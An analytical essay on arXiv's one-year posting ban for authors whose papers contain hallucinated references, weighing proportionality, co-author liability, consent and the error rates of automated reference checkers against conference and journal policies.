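Researchers in machine learning and physics use the date of a preprint to show who had a result first. NeurIPS (2026) allows preprints during its anonymous review partly so that authors can have "the date-stamp of a public preprint". The date also affects how reviewers judge originality. For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS told reviewers not to reject a submission because of similar work that had appeared online after 1 March, whether on arXiv or in a published paper. ICML, another large machine learning conference, protects authors from comparison with work made public less than two months before the deadline (*Peer-review Ethics*).

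Delay can remove that protection. In the example, the researcher finishes the second paper on 15 June 2027. If a rival posts the same result on arXiv on 1 July, that paper will be eleven weeks old by the September deadline. Under a two-month rule, reviewers could treat it as earlier work, and the researcher who finished first would have no arXiv date to show them.

The researcher can establish a public date for a paper in other ways. ICLR handles submissions through OpenReview, a public reviewing site, where other people can cite a paper while its authors are still anonymous. After the decisions, ICLR reveals who wrote each submission, including rejected ones. The first paper in the example would therefore appear under the researcher's name in December 2026, six months before arXiv would take it. A banned author can also post a paper on another server or a personal website. Physicists and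 mathematicians would have to rely more on other servers or personal websites, because journals normally keep submissions confidential.

Banned researchers can still post papers on their own websites, but people who follow new arXiv papers in their field will not see them there. A well-known researcher can email a paper to the few people whose attention matters most, but a doctoral student applying for jobs during the ban may badly need strangers to find it.

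### Is a year too harsh?

Within a week of the thread, Times Higher Education reported that some scholars considered a year too harsh for a first offence. In Grove's article on research sanctions, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared a hallucinated reference to driving 3 mph over the speed limit, which deserves a ticket and not "the death penalty". He does think people should have a lower opinion of authors who include such references. When he argued this on X, other users called him a fraud and a "pathetic loser", and one promised to complain to his employer.

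Stephen Vainker, the independent researcher, told Grove that a one-year publication ban should be the "absolute minimum" and is "lenient, if anything". David Sanders, the Purdue biologist, wants retractions as well as bans, even when the error was unintentional. Sholto David, who found altered images in papers from a Harvard-affiliated cancer institute, said arXiv's policy "seems reasonable at first glance" and that others might adopt it if it works.

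They disagree partly because Miller and Eric Rasmusen, the Indiana economist, are mainly concerned with the harm a false reference does, while Sanders and Vainker care more about the carelessness it reveals. Vainker also doubts that milder treatment would deter anyone.

Miller has the better argument on harm, because anyone who looks up a false reference will soon find that it is false. Rasmusen adds that good scholars should not waste their talent on correcting page numbers, although arXiv is not proposing to ban anyone for a wrong one. The damage comes mostly from repetition. The programme chairs of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, warned in a statement that such "ghost references" spread into other work. Tens of thousands of them a year are a serious nuisance, but a one-year ban is far out of proportion to the harm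 any single one does.

The carelessness is harder to excuse. In a blog post criticising the NeurIPS board's response, Jessica argues that authors who let an LLM handle their citations and leave no time to check the results either do not understand the mistakes LLMs make or do not prioritise accuracy. Machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to know about those mistakes. She thinks it matters little whether a particular mistake was accidental, because excusing it tempts other authors to take the same risk.

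Miller replies that accidents happen to careful people. Economics papers pass back and forth between several co-authors, and ordinary software now includes AI. A stroke weakened his dominant hand, and he can imagine pressing "delete" on a bad citation without the keyboard registering it. These are good reasons for arXiv to listen to an author's explanation on appeal. Miller also complains that arXiv expects every author to check every citation, even though some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. This objection is weaker, because one person can check the list for the whole team. The expense is large only if all the co-authors feel they must repeat the work to protect themselves.

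Carelessness also varies in degree, and the announced penalty hardly reflects this. Sanders would treat hallucinated references as possible misconduct if they are repeated and show "intentionality or recklessness". By that standard, a paper with 25 invented sources is much worse than a paper with one, but Dietterich announced the same one-year ban for both. Sigurðsson's reference to "the reason for the suspension" leaves some room for distinctions in the second stage. An author who made one slip might be able to post preprints again after a year, while one who submitted placeholder data might have to produce three reviewed papers first. Sigurðsson gave no examples, so it is unclear whether arXiv makes this distinction in practice.

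Deterrence is the best argument for a long ban. Vainker thinks the threat of retraction was enough when everyone in a field knew everyone else, but that few authors now fear getting caught. If the harm of a ban is proportional to its length, and arXiv caught three times as many offenders, a four-month ban would deter authors about as well as a one-year ban does now. The few authors it catches therefore get longer bans because it misses so many others.

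Achal Agrawal, who founded the nonprofit India Research Watch, considers punishments necessary until institutions stop rewarding researchers for the quantity of their work, "even when sometimes they might be unfair", though he calls them "short-term and unsustainable solutions". He successfully lobbied India's main research agency to make grant applicants declare any retractions from the past five years.

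Severe penalties can also discourage honesty. David fears that if governments and funders punish researchers and universities for retractions, universities will be less willing to retract bad work. arXiv's ban could create a similar problem, because an author who discovers a hallucinated reference in a posted paper now has a reason to keep quiet about it. When Kyunghyun Cho publicly acknowledged miscitations in January, arXiv had not yet announced a fixed penalty. arXiv could remove much of this risk by promising not to ban authors who report their own mistakes before anyone else does, but neither Dietterich nor Sigurðsson has mentioned such an exemption.

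Miller also predicts that hallucinated references "won't be a thing in a few years, even months", because AI is improving so quickly. They were still becoming more common in biomedical journals in early 2026. If he is right, the rule will soon affect almost nobody, so his prediction gives little reason to oppose it.

A one-year ban seems defensible for a paper full of invented sources, or for one with a chatbot's instructions still attached to a table of results, but excessive for one false entry in an otherwise careful bibliography. A ban of two or three months for a first minor case, with a full year for a second, would fit this range of errors better, though some of the people Sigurðsson most wants to keep out would be back sooner.

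### Publishing somewhere else

Natalie Khalil founded Reviewer 3, a platform that uses AI to help researchers with peer review. She told Nature that arXiv was treating a symptom of the problem, not its cause, since a banned researcher "will still do research, just elsewhere". Dietterich replied that platforms need to work together to remove faulty references and other questionable LLM output. He said the fact that irresponsible researchers can publish elsewhere "is not a justification for allowing them to post it on arXiv".

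Dietterich's answer is sufficient if the aim is to protect arXiv's readers and reduce its moderators' work. arXiv can bar people for those reasons whether or not other venues do the same. But Khalil is right that the ban by itself may not reduce the amount of bad research, and Dietterich more or less concedes this when he calls for cooperation.

Some conferences already have policies that allow them to share the names of people who break their rules. ICML collects the names of people who have violated its ethical standards and may give them to other conferences or journals that ask. NeurIPS includes "sharing of identities with sister conferences" among its possible penalties. Dietterich and Sigurðsson have not said that arXiv will share the names of banned authors. If it did, Miller's phrase "death penalty" would be much less of an exaggeration, because banned authors, including any banned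 by mistake, would find it harder to move their work elsewhere.

The second stage deliberately sends authors to reviewers elsewhere, who are already overloaded. ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for several language-processing conferences, received 17,087 submissions in its May 2026 round, 62% more than in January, while the number of qualified reviewers grew by only 23%. Bans would add little to this load. Even thirty bans a month, with three papers from each author, would produce about 1,100 papers a year, spread across all journals and conferences, and many of those authors would have sought peer review anyway.

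### Sanctions at conferences

AI conferences usually penalize only the paper, and its authors can still submit others. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR rejected every submission in which it confirmed a hallucinated reference, regardless of the quality of the research. Software first checked references against several databases and web search results. It raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper, and authors could appeal. Ha mentions only two people when describing arXiv's procedure, although arXiv's penalty is heavier.

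ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for procedural and content violations combined, and did not say how many of these had false references. Its rule for 2027, in the *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, sounds more flexible. A "substantial falsehood" produced by an LLM violates the code of ethics and "might lead to desk rejection" (rejection without full review).

ACL acted later in the process, when authors had more to lose. Its final checks for the 2026 conference caught more than 100 papers that had already passed peer review. After human experts confirmed the problem, the chairs rejected the papers, acknowledging that some authors might have already made travel plans. ACL then required these authors to go through the normal resubmission process but announced no ban. It also applied the rule to false references "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", which avoids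 the gap in arXiv's announcement.

For some people, a rejection would hurt more than a year without arXiv. A doctoral student with a single paper might lose the acceptance needed to graduate or get a job. A laboratory head who publishes fifteen papers a year would barely notice one rejection but would find an arXiv ban very awkward. ACL's usual response is milder once it has published a paper. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) provides for public corrections or, in rare cases, retraction.

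NeurIPS's 2026 handbook classes hallucinated citations as a violation of its Code of Conduct. For breaches of a separate Code of Ethics, NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication, inform the authors' institutions or impose sanctions at future conferences, but the handbook does not specify which of these, if any, would apply to a false reference. NeurIPS could in principle be harsher than arXiv, although its board was notably forgiving about the 2025 papers.

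ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), approved in September, comes closest to arXiv's approach. It allows the organisers to penalise or even ban accounts that "systematically submit or endorse low-quality work". A single paper would not normally meet that description, so an author who has made one mistake faces less risk than under arXiv's ban, while the policy still targets much the same people as Sigurðsson wants to stop.

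arXiv does have a good reason to go beyond rejection. An author whom ICLR rejects has missed an annual deadline and must start again at another conference or wait. arXiv has no deadlines, so an author could delete the false reference and resubmit the paper the next day. Some period of exclusion is needed to make rejection cost anything, though a few months would already cost about as much as a missed conference.

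### Journals, SocArXiv and the courts

Journals tend to be more lenient. The British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers in May 2026 over suspected AI-generated references, and Vainker is pressing it to retract more. When its editors find suspect references in a new submission, they may reject it or ask the author for corrections, depending on how serious the errors are. Many authors face no consequences, since publishers had taken no action on almost all the affected papers in The Lancet's audit.

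SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, has concentrated on which papers to accept. Under its *Moderation Policy* (2025), moderators must reject work that appears fraudulent or is not even minimally informative. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months. Cohen, its director, announced a new AI policy in March 2026 and said the pause had relieved moderators and given them time to write it. He promised human judgement and appeals, and mentioned no fixed-term ban for authors. The pause was easier on careless authors than arXiv's rule, but it was harder on careful authors because they could not post even a sound, well-checked paper about AI models.

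Grove reports that a major American appeals court suspended two attorneys for the same fault. They were barred from practising before it for six months because they had repeatedly filed briefs citing cases that an AI system had invented. The arXiv ban lasts twice as long and can follow a first offence, but the author can keep working and publish in any journal that will take the paper. A court suspension threatens a lawyer's income, and a false precedent could affect a client's case.

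## Why every co-author is liable, and Vitomir Kovanovic's objection

The American court suspended the attorneys who had filed the false citations, but arXiv's penalty applies to every co-author, including those who had nothing to do with the faulty passage. The scientist who blogs as luispedro thought this was the biggest objection to the ban. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University's Centre for Change and Complexity in Learning, argued against it in The Conversation in May 2026.

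### Where joint responsibility comes from

Dietterich repeated arXiv's existing rule that each author is responsible for the whole paper, but did not say outright that arXiv would ban every author. Readers such as Economist Writing Every Day understood him to mean that it would, and CERN Courier reported in July that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible.

Medical journals have a similar principle. *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), requires an author to have contributed substantially to the work's design or data, helped to draft or critically review the text, approved the final version and agreed "to be accountable for all aspects of the work". Members of large groups must meet the same criteria. The committee, which expanded its advice on AI in January (ICMJE, 2026), also holds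 people responsible for any AI-assisted material they submit and tells them to review it carefully.

ICMJE defines accountability fairly narrowly. Authors agree to make sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity. They should also know which colleague is responsible for each part and trust that colleague's integrity. An author who learns of a false reference and promptly gets it corrected has arguably done what ICMJE asks, but arXiv could still ban that author. Even so, the Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* warns that the ICMJE criteria are "not always practical" as research becomes more complex.

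In 2002, after investigations found that Jan Hendrik Schön at Bell Labs and Victor Ninov at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had misrepresented and fabricated data, the American Physical Society (APS) had to decide how much a co-author answers for. Germany's main research funding agency, the DFG, already had a rule that authors are "always jointly responsible" for what they publish. William Brinkman, the APS president, called that unworkable because scientists often bring one specific skill to a project and take no part in the detailed research, according to Physics Today's *New APS Ethics Guidelines Address Research Misconduct and Professional Responsibilities* (2003). The society's council debated the case of an undergraduate or junior scientist "far down the chain" who has earned a place on the author list but, in most people's view, cannot answer for the total content.

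The council divided responsibility among co-authors. Under APS's *Supplementary Guidelines on Responsibilities of Coauthors and Collaborators* (2002), some co-authors are responsible for the entire paper, including those who write the manuscript, vouch for the critical data or lead junior colleagues. Someone who made a specific, limited contribution may have only limited responsibility for the rest. But every collaboration should have a process for checking its results, and every co-author should know about that process and be able to review the manuscript before submission. arXiv, which began in physics, is therefore stricter than APS.

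Dietterich and Sigurðsson have not explained at any length why arXiv prefers the stricter principle, but there are good practical reasons for it. A moderator can tell that a reference is false, but not which of six authors added it. If arXiv banned only the person who submitted the paper, a group could have its most expendable member submit, and a different member the next time. Joint liability also covers people who sign papers they have never read. Dietterich told Nature that some of the AI-generated content comes from paper mills, and a customer who buys a place on an author list shares the blame.

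### Kovanovic's argument

Kovanovic, whose article ScienceAlert (2026) republished, thinks that some kind of sanction for reckless use of AI, such as including hallucinated references, is a good idea. But he objects to punishing everyone on the author list.

Kovanovic argues that when people often did research alone or in groups of two or three, it was reasonable to expect each author to take responsibility for the whole paper. Many papers now have four or five authors, and a growing number have hundreds, each working on their own specialty and trusting their colleagues to do the same. If one author among dozens or hundreds includes a hallucinated reference, he says, "banning the lot seems harsh". He adds that arXiv does not ban anyone for promoting fringe theories or using poor evidence, and he would rather have AI systems check the references.

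The history is broadly right, but it does not show that shared responsibility is out of date for most papers. Five people can read a twenty-page manuscript about as easily as three can. Kovanovic's argument applies only to much larger teams. luispedro, who has worked in both computer science and the life sciences, describes those teams better. In some fields, luispedro says, a paper takes less than a year of one person's work and has two or three authors who all know it intimately. In others, it takes more than ten years of work by 20 or 30 authors, several of whom were never active on the project at the same time. Some of them could not judge the whole paper even in principle, because they collaborate precisely to share expertise.

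Kovanovic is also right that specialists have to trust one another, as when a clinician can't evaluate a statistician's model. But a co-author doesn't need special expertise to look up a cited paper or notice a chatbot's question in the middle of a summary, and Dietterich's examples are all errors of this kind. So although arXiv's policy makes authors responsible for everything in their papers, the ban as he announced it doesn't punish a clinician for missing a bad statistical model.

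A co-author can still miss an obvious error through no fault of their own. If an LLM corrupts a correct bibliography just before the deadline, as happened to Jessica's friend, a colleague who read the paper the evening before will have seen nothing wrong. ICMJE's standard is that nobody should submit a version the other authors have not approved, so the person who made the late change would be at fault. But arXiv sees only the submitted file and would have to take the authors' word for what happened.

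The comparison with fringe theories does not help Kovanovic's case against joint liability. If arXiv did ban people for poor evidence, it would still have to choose which authors to ban. Banning all of them would be less fair than it is for false references, because judging evidence often requires knowledge that some co-authors lack. He also ends by calling the offences "relatively minor", which fits badly with calling hallucinated references reckless. But his main conclusion holds for large teams. If 29 people relied on a colleague in good faith, it is hard to justify banning them all for anything they did themselves.

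### Can every author check every reference?

Jim Miller had another objection to making every author check every citation, besides the time it would take. In a reply that Wilkins quoted, he asked what happens if the cited work is in a language that one author doesn't know, or concerns technical material that only a co-author understands. The ban requires only that the source exists, though these would be serious obstacles if authors also had to confirm that each source supports the claim attached to it. An economist who reads no Chinese can paste a title or DOI into a search engine to see whether a matching record comes up. If nothing does, the colleague who added the reference can supply a copy.

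Wilkins portrayed the critics as a vocal minority who want to use AI for original research without being held responsible for its errors. Their quoted remarks do not support this. Luca Ambrogioni conceded that false citations were more serious than leftover prompts, but thought a lasting penalty for one sloppy mistake was absurd. Neal Amin, a former neuroscientist and biotech founder, called the policy an overreaction and said this was "how gatekeeping starts". Neither said that authors should escape responsibility altogether. luispedro thought the critics were partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because their objection to joint punishment had made them look "soft on AI-slop".

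Having one author check the references for everyone is the kind of process APS recommends, provided all the co-authors know who is doing it. arXiv has not said whether it would accept this as a defence if the checker missed something, but a proper check would catch any false references before submission.

Joint liability gives a team a strong reason to organise the reference check. In the earlier illustration, checking 40 references took 80 minutes and a banned author lost 200 hours of work, so a single author should check if the chance of punishment is above about 0.7%. Ten co-authors would lose 2,000 hours between them, so one check is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.07%. If all ten repeat the check, they spend more than 13 hours on it and gain very little. The greater danger is that each of them assumes somebody else has done it, so the team should agree on who will check.

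### Collaborations with thousands of members

Pierre Colmez, replying to Dietterich's thread, predicted "a lot of fun" in fields where papers have an infinite number of co-authors. High-energy and nuclear physics come closest to this. APS noted in 2003 that a typical paper in those fields might have as many as 500 authors, each of whom had contributed significantly to a small part of the project.

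Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv would not suspend every author in a team of thousands. arXiv would leave the collaboration to identify the member who had posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main sanction. It would flag that member's later submissions for close inspection and might also suspend the member. He said there had been several cases of members bypassing their collaboration's internal process and of outsiders adding a collaboration to a paper without telling it.

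This is a good answer to the most extreme version of Kovanovic's objection, but Sigurðsson's examples all involve someone who broke the collaboration's rules. Internal reviewers can also miss a hallucinated reference. In that case no member has posted without clearance, and the collaboration would have to trace the reference to whoever added it. Sigurðsson did not discuss this case, but it would be consistent with his approach for arXiv to leave it to the collaboration too.

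### Teams of five to fifty

A dozen researchers at four universities usually have no internal review committee and nobody with authority to discipline the others. Sigurðsson gave no minimum size for the exception he described, so a team of 30 cannot tell whether it qualifies. If it does not, arXiv holds all 30 responsible by default.

Such cases may be fairly uncommon, because Zhao and colleagues found that hallucination rates fall sharply as teams get larger, but each one affects many more people. Even if a paper with three authors were five times as likely to contain a false reference as a paper with 30, the larger paper would put nearly three times as many bystanders at risk on average, because a ban would affect 29 of them instead of two.

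The risk to an individual depends on how many papers they sign. Consider a careful researcher who joins twelve papers a year, each with a 0.5% chance of containing a colleague's undetected false reference. If the papers are independent of one another, then:

yearly risk of exposure = 1 − (1 − 0.005)¹² ≈ 5.8%

Over five years the risk is about 26%. The 0.5% is a fairly optimistic assumption. If it were 3.6%, the rise that Zhao and colleagues measured in lightly affected arXiv papers, the yearly risk would be about 36%.

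An exposed researcher would be banned only if arXiv found the reference. If it caught one such paper in thirty, the researcher in the first example would have about a 0.2% chance of a ban each year, or roughly 6% over a thirty-year career. The researcher could greatly reduce this risk by looking up the references in all twelve papers, which would take 16 hours a year at 80 minutes per paper. It is reasonable to expect someone who signs that many papers to do this, or to make sure a colleague does.

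Junior authors are in a weaker position. Sholto David told Grove that some of the new sanctions in research risk catching people out in a way that is unfair, "especially to students". He was discussing penalties for retractions, but the concern also applies to arXiv's ban. A doctoral student may not feel able to ask a professor whether the references are real, and may need arXiv more than the professor does. luispedro argues that responsibility should fall on those with the power to change things, and points out that corresponding authors in the life sciences already get more of the credit.

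Dietterich's thread and Sigurðsson's interview also leave unclear how the ban affects a banned author's other collaborators. If arXiv refuses every paper with that author's name on it, five colleagues who did nothing wrong must either wait for the ban to end or dishonestly leave the name off. If one of the five can submit the paper instead, the ban hardly affects people who work in teams. luispedro assumes that a banned junior author could no longer be a normal co-author on a preprint.

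arXiv could make the rule fairer for mid-sized teams by following the division in the APS guidelines. It would ban the submitting author and whoever led the work, and give the others a warning that turned into a ban if they signed a second offending paper within a year. In the example above, the careful researcher's yearly risk of appearing on two such papers is only about 0.16%. For someone who signs twelve papers a year with a 20% chance of a false reference in each, it is 73%. These figures again assume independent papers, and a researcher who keeps working with the same careless colleague would run a higher risk than 0.16%. After the first warning, though, they would know about it.

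A paper mill could abuse this arrangement by giving each customer only one place on an author list, so arXiv would need to keep the power to ban every co-author when a paper is plainly fabricated. That power would still be narrower than the present default, and it would apply to the people Sigurðsson says the extra penalty is largely meant to stop.

### Names added without consent

Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician, asked Dietterich how arXiv could tell whether authors had agreed to appear on a paper. He wanted to know whether arXiv would ban him too if somebody generated a worthless paper and uploaded it with his name on it. Other researchers had the same worry, according to The Decoder. Somebody might falsely list a co-author to borrow a famous name, but under joint liability they could also do it to get a rival banned.

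Sigurðsson answered that joint responsibility applies only if every listed author consented to being listed. He called adding an author without their knowledge "a major academic misconduct" that would generally lead arXiv to refer the case to the relevant institutions. By arXiv's stated principle, then, Kontorovich would not be held responsible, but it would be difficult to prove that he had not agreed.

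arXiv relies on the submitter for this. Anyone submitting a joint paper has to affirm that the co-authors have consented, and someone prepared to invent a co-author will presumably affirm that as well. arXiv's *Authority Records* page explains that the submitter receives a password for the paper and should share it with the other authors, who can use it to link the paper to their own accounts. This is voluntary. A co-author who never does it is still on the author list, and arXiv may have only a name to go on when it decides whose account to suspend.

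arXiv also says that it will not adjudicate disputes about authorship. It tells people to take them to the submitter's institution, which may send arXiv its findings. Someone who suspects falsified authorship can contact arXiv directly with a complete explanation, but may not use this as an "authorship dispute by proxy".

Someone listed as a co-author by a stranger should have little trouble under these rules. It would be much harder for someone who helped with an early draft, heard nothing for a year and then found their name on a paper with six invented references. arXiv refuses to decide disputes of this kind, but it has to decide whether that person consented before it imposes a ban. University investigations are often slow, so waiting for one could take up much of the one-year ban. arXiv could at least hold off on banning anyone who denies consent until their institution replies.

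Kontorovich also raised the reverse case, in which two people write a bad paper together and only one submits it. After a ban, the other could claim they never agreed. If arXiv accepts such denials too easily, joint liability will mainly punish people who are honest about their part in the paper.

Felipe Herrera, who supported the ban, replied to Dietterich that arXiv would need some kind of confirmation from co-authors to prevent misuse. The simplest version would be for arXiv to email every listed author and post the paper once they had all agreed. This would protect people in Kontorovich's position and create a record that made false denials harder. ICMJE already recommends a similar practice, advising journal editors to copy all correspondence to every listed author.

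Confirmation has drawbacks for a site whose main attraction is speed. One co-author on holiday could delay a paper for weeks, and collaborations with thousands of members would need an exemption. A paper mill could supply email addresses it controlled, so arXiv would have to check addresses against existing accounts or institutional records. arXiv could avoid most of the delay by posting papers as usual and making only confirmed authors jointly liable. Cautious authors would then have a reason never to confirm, unless arXiv offered something in return. It already has a suitable incentive in mathematics, where claiming authorship of an earlier joint paper can help a new author get automatic endorsement.

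## Checking references by machine instead of banning authors

Vitomir Kovanovic, who objects to banning a whole team for one member's hallucinated reference, would rather have software do most of the checking. In the article that ScienceAlert republished, he writes that current AI systems can look up every entry in a reference list, and a person can then examine the ones they flag. Zhao and colleagues also prefer automatic checks to policing individual authors. More than a dozen such programs already exist, and several publishers use them. The programs' main weakness is that they flag many real references.

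### How a reference checker works

The program first has to find the bibliography, separate its entries and split each one into title, authors, journal, year and identifiers. This is harder than it sounds because a PDF records where letters sit on a page, not which of them form a title. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, examined 5,514 citations in 50 survey papers about AI and could not match 17% of them to any work. İlter attributed 78.5% of these failures to text that the software had garbled while reading the PDF, and only 5.1%, or 48 citations, to pure invention. The paper now has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

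Language models can repair much of this damage. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a checker called CiteTracer. It extracted the authors correctly from 85.6% of entries with fixed rules alone, and from 98.2% when a language model reread the text.

CiteTracer then searches for the reference, first in a store of references it has already verified, then through any link or DOI in the entry, then in eight scholarly databases and finally on the web. It stops as soon as it finds a matching record, so most real references take little work to check. The usual databases are Crossref, which registers DOIs for publishers, and the open catalogues OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Their coverage is best for recent journal articles in English. Many older books and reports have no DOI, and small journals in other languages may not appear. Software, blog posts and forum threads are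 often legitimate sources but cannot be confirmed in a scholarly index, so Li and colleagues put them in a separate class for a person to examine.

The database itself may be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations*, by Denny and colleagues, examined 828 references in computing education papers where the cited authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. The largest group, 229 references, was correct in the published PDF but garbled in the publisher's data. In one case, the name Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar".

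The program then has to decide whether a record it has found is close enough to the reference. Naser used a simple formula, with each part scored out of 100:

match score = 0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words across both. A reference needed a score of at least 80 to count as real. If the software misreads three words of a real paper's ten-word title, the titles share seven words out of thirteen. The reference then scores only about 72 and fails, even with the right authors and year. A reference with a real title and year but entirely invented authors scores exactly 80 and passes.

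That second case is common. Of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 paired a real paper's title with at least some false authors. Giving authors more weight would catch more of these. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that relies mainly on mismatched authors, and it flagged 94 of the 100 hallucinated citations on GPTZero's NeurIPS list. But people also make honest mistakes in author lists, often by leaving out a name, so a stricter rule also produces more false alarms.

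A web search can find real works that the databases lack, if the program really performs one. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose chatbots did not reliably search even when told to. A search can also turn up a hallucinated reference in other papers' bibliographies, which the program can mistake for evidence that the work exists. A person then checks any references that remain unresolved, and may have to look through a journal's archive to settle a single entry.

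### Error rates in recent tests

Three studies from 2026 tested reference checkers on both real and false references, so they measured false alarms as well as misses. Badalova and Mayr ran five openly available tools on 104 references from three documents. Shi and colleagues tested chatbots, GPTZero and their own system, CiteAudit, on 3,356 references from real manuscripts and scholarly sites. Li and colleagues took genuine references, altered some, and put them all in PDFs.

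| Checker | Test | Real references flagged as false | False references missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 36 of 71 (51%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 34 of 71 (48%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| Hallucinator | Badalova and Mayr | 28 of 71 (39%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 53 of 71 (75%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 20 of 71 (28%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
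| CiteAudit | Shi and colleagues | 149 of 2,889 (5%) | 23 of 467 (5%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Shi and colleagues | 412 of 2,889 (14%) | 116 of 467 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 | Shi and colleagues | 1,379 of 2,889 (48%) | 101 of 467 (22%) |
| GPTZero | Shi and colleagues | 1,358 of 2,889 (47%) | 129 of 467 (28%) |
| CiteTracer | Li and colleagues | 69 of 1,015 (7%) | 2 of 1,132 (0.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Li and colleagues | 50 of 1,015 (5%) | 104 of 1,132 (9%) |
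| Claude Opus 4.7 | Li and colleagues | 20 of 1,015 (2%) | 168 of 1,132 (15%) |

The three tests are not directly comparable. Badalova and Mayr's sample is small, and their 33 bad references include some with wrong DOIs or outdated publication details, which are not hallucinations. Li and colleagues' false references mostly contain a single altered field, such as a year, so they are harder to spot than a wholly invented paper. CiteTracer marked another 23 real references as uncertain, and somebody would have to check those too.

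The two best systems are the ones their developers tested themselves. Results on artificial references can also be misleading. In a second, partly artificial test by Shi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references, but it wrongly flagged nearly half of the real references in the test drawn from real sources. Shi and colleagues call the two sets of results strongly consistent, which is hard to accept for false alarms.

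GPTZero raised far fewer false alarms in practice than in that test. Naddaf and Quill report that it screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and flagged 9,000 for people to check. That is 1.3% of the total, so its false alarm rate there cannot have been much higher, even if every flag was wrong. The company presumably set a higher threshold for flagging citations at ICLR than in its public product, because each ICLR flag meant work for its staff. False alarm rates therefore depend heavily on how large a discrepancy the operator ignores.

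Counts of affected papers vary for the same reason. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) used RefChecker, then web searches for unresolved cases, and ignored small errors in years or journals. It reported at least two likely hallucinated references in about 5% of NeurIPS papers from 2025. GPTZero, whose staff confirmed each case by hand, had earlier found at least one in only about 1.1% of the papers it scanned. Either GPTZero missed many hallucinated references, or much of RefChecker's count is false alarms.

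### What a 1% false alarm rate would mean for arXiv

Suppose arXiv ran a checker that wrongly flagged only 1% of real references, which would be better than anything in the table. A faultless paper with 40 references gets through without a flag only if the checker is right 40 times in a row:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

If arXiv received 30,000 faultless papers in a month, with 1.2 million references in total, the checker would raise about 12,000 false alarms and flag about 9,900 of the papers. At the 0.39% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, the same number of references would include about 4,700 hallucinated ones. Even if the checker caught them all, more than 70% of its alarms would be false.

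| False alarm rate per reference | Faultless papers flagged | False alarms per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.9% (about 1,200) | 1,200 |
| 1% | 33% (about 9,900) | 12,000 |
| 5% | 87% (about 26,000) | 60,000 |

Computing costs would be small. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper in one large scan, and at that rate arXiv would spend about $1,200 a month. Under Crossref's *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability* (2026), anyone who supplies an email address can run three searches a second, so 1.2 million searches would take 4.6 days. The time people need to check false alarms is a bigger problem. At two minutes each, 12,000 false alarms would take 400 hours a month, and the difficult ones take much longer.

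False alarms probably affect fewer papers than the calculation suggests, because they tend to cluster rather than fall at random. One badly formatted bibliography can produce a dozen. ICLR's chairs told Nature that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, whereas 9,000 flags spread at random over all the submissions would have hit about 7,000. The chairs may also have counted only manuscripts that were still suspicious after a first look. Li and colleagues collected hallucinated citations from 647 submissions that ICLR rejected for containing them, so human checkers seem to have cleared about a third of the flagged manuscripts.

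arXiv could reduce the work by examining only papers with several flags. Sakai and colleagues found that papers with many suspicious references usually did contain hallucinated ones, and recommend a closer look once a paper has three or four. With a 1% false alarm rate, fewer than 1% of faultless papers would reach three flags by chance, or about 225 a month. But most affected papers have only one or two hallucinated references, so this rule would let most of them through.

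A better solution is to give the flagged references to the authors. An author whose reference is wrongly flagged probably has the cited paper on their computer and can settle the matter in a minute, whereas a moderator has to look for it. The 9,900 authors in the example would have only one or two flags each. Denny and colleagues similarly recommend that conferences use software that explains each flag and returns it to the authors before review begins.

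### Screening by publishers

Publishers already use software roughly as Kovanovic suggests, although they have paid editors to handle the results. Wiley's platform automatically screens submissions for referencing errors and alerts the editors, who decide what to do, according to a British Educational Research Association statement that Grove quotes. IOP Publishing runs a tool from Grounded AI on submissions to all the journals it owns. Frontiers built its own tool, which flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some turn out to be harmless.

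The consequences for authors vary. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends a paper back to its authors if it has worrying references, and usually rejects it if these make up more than a small proportion of its citations. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the Review of International Political Economy, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of false references. She finds them with plagiarism software that compares reference lists with published ones, then checks the odd ones herself. Authors may not resubmit the same paper to her, but they may submit others.

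Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, says his software finds about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch a large share of them. But he sells the software, and journals also reject many bad papers for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues found that about 85% of the hallucinated references in bioRxiv preprints remained in the published versions. Both findings could be right if journals are good at rejecting the worst papers but seldom correct the references in those they accept.

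### Why arXiv has been cautious

Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that he is cautious because new tools take a lot of work to test and install but have a "short useful lifetime".

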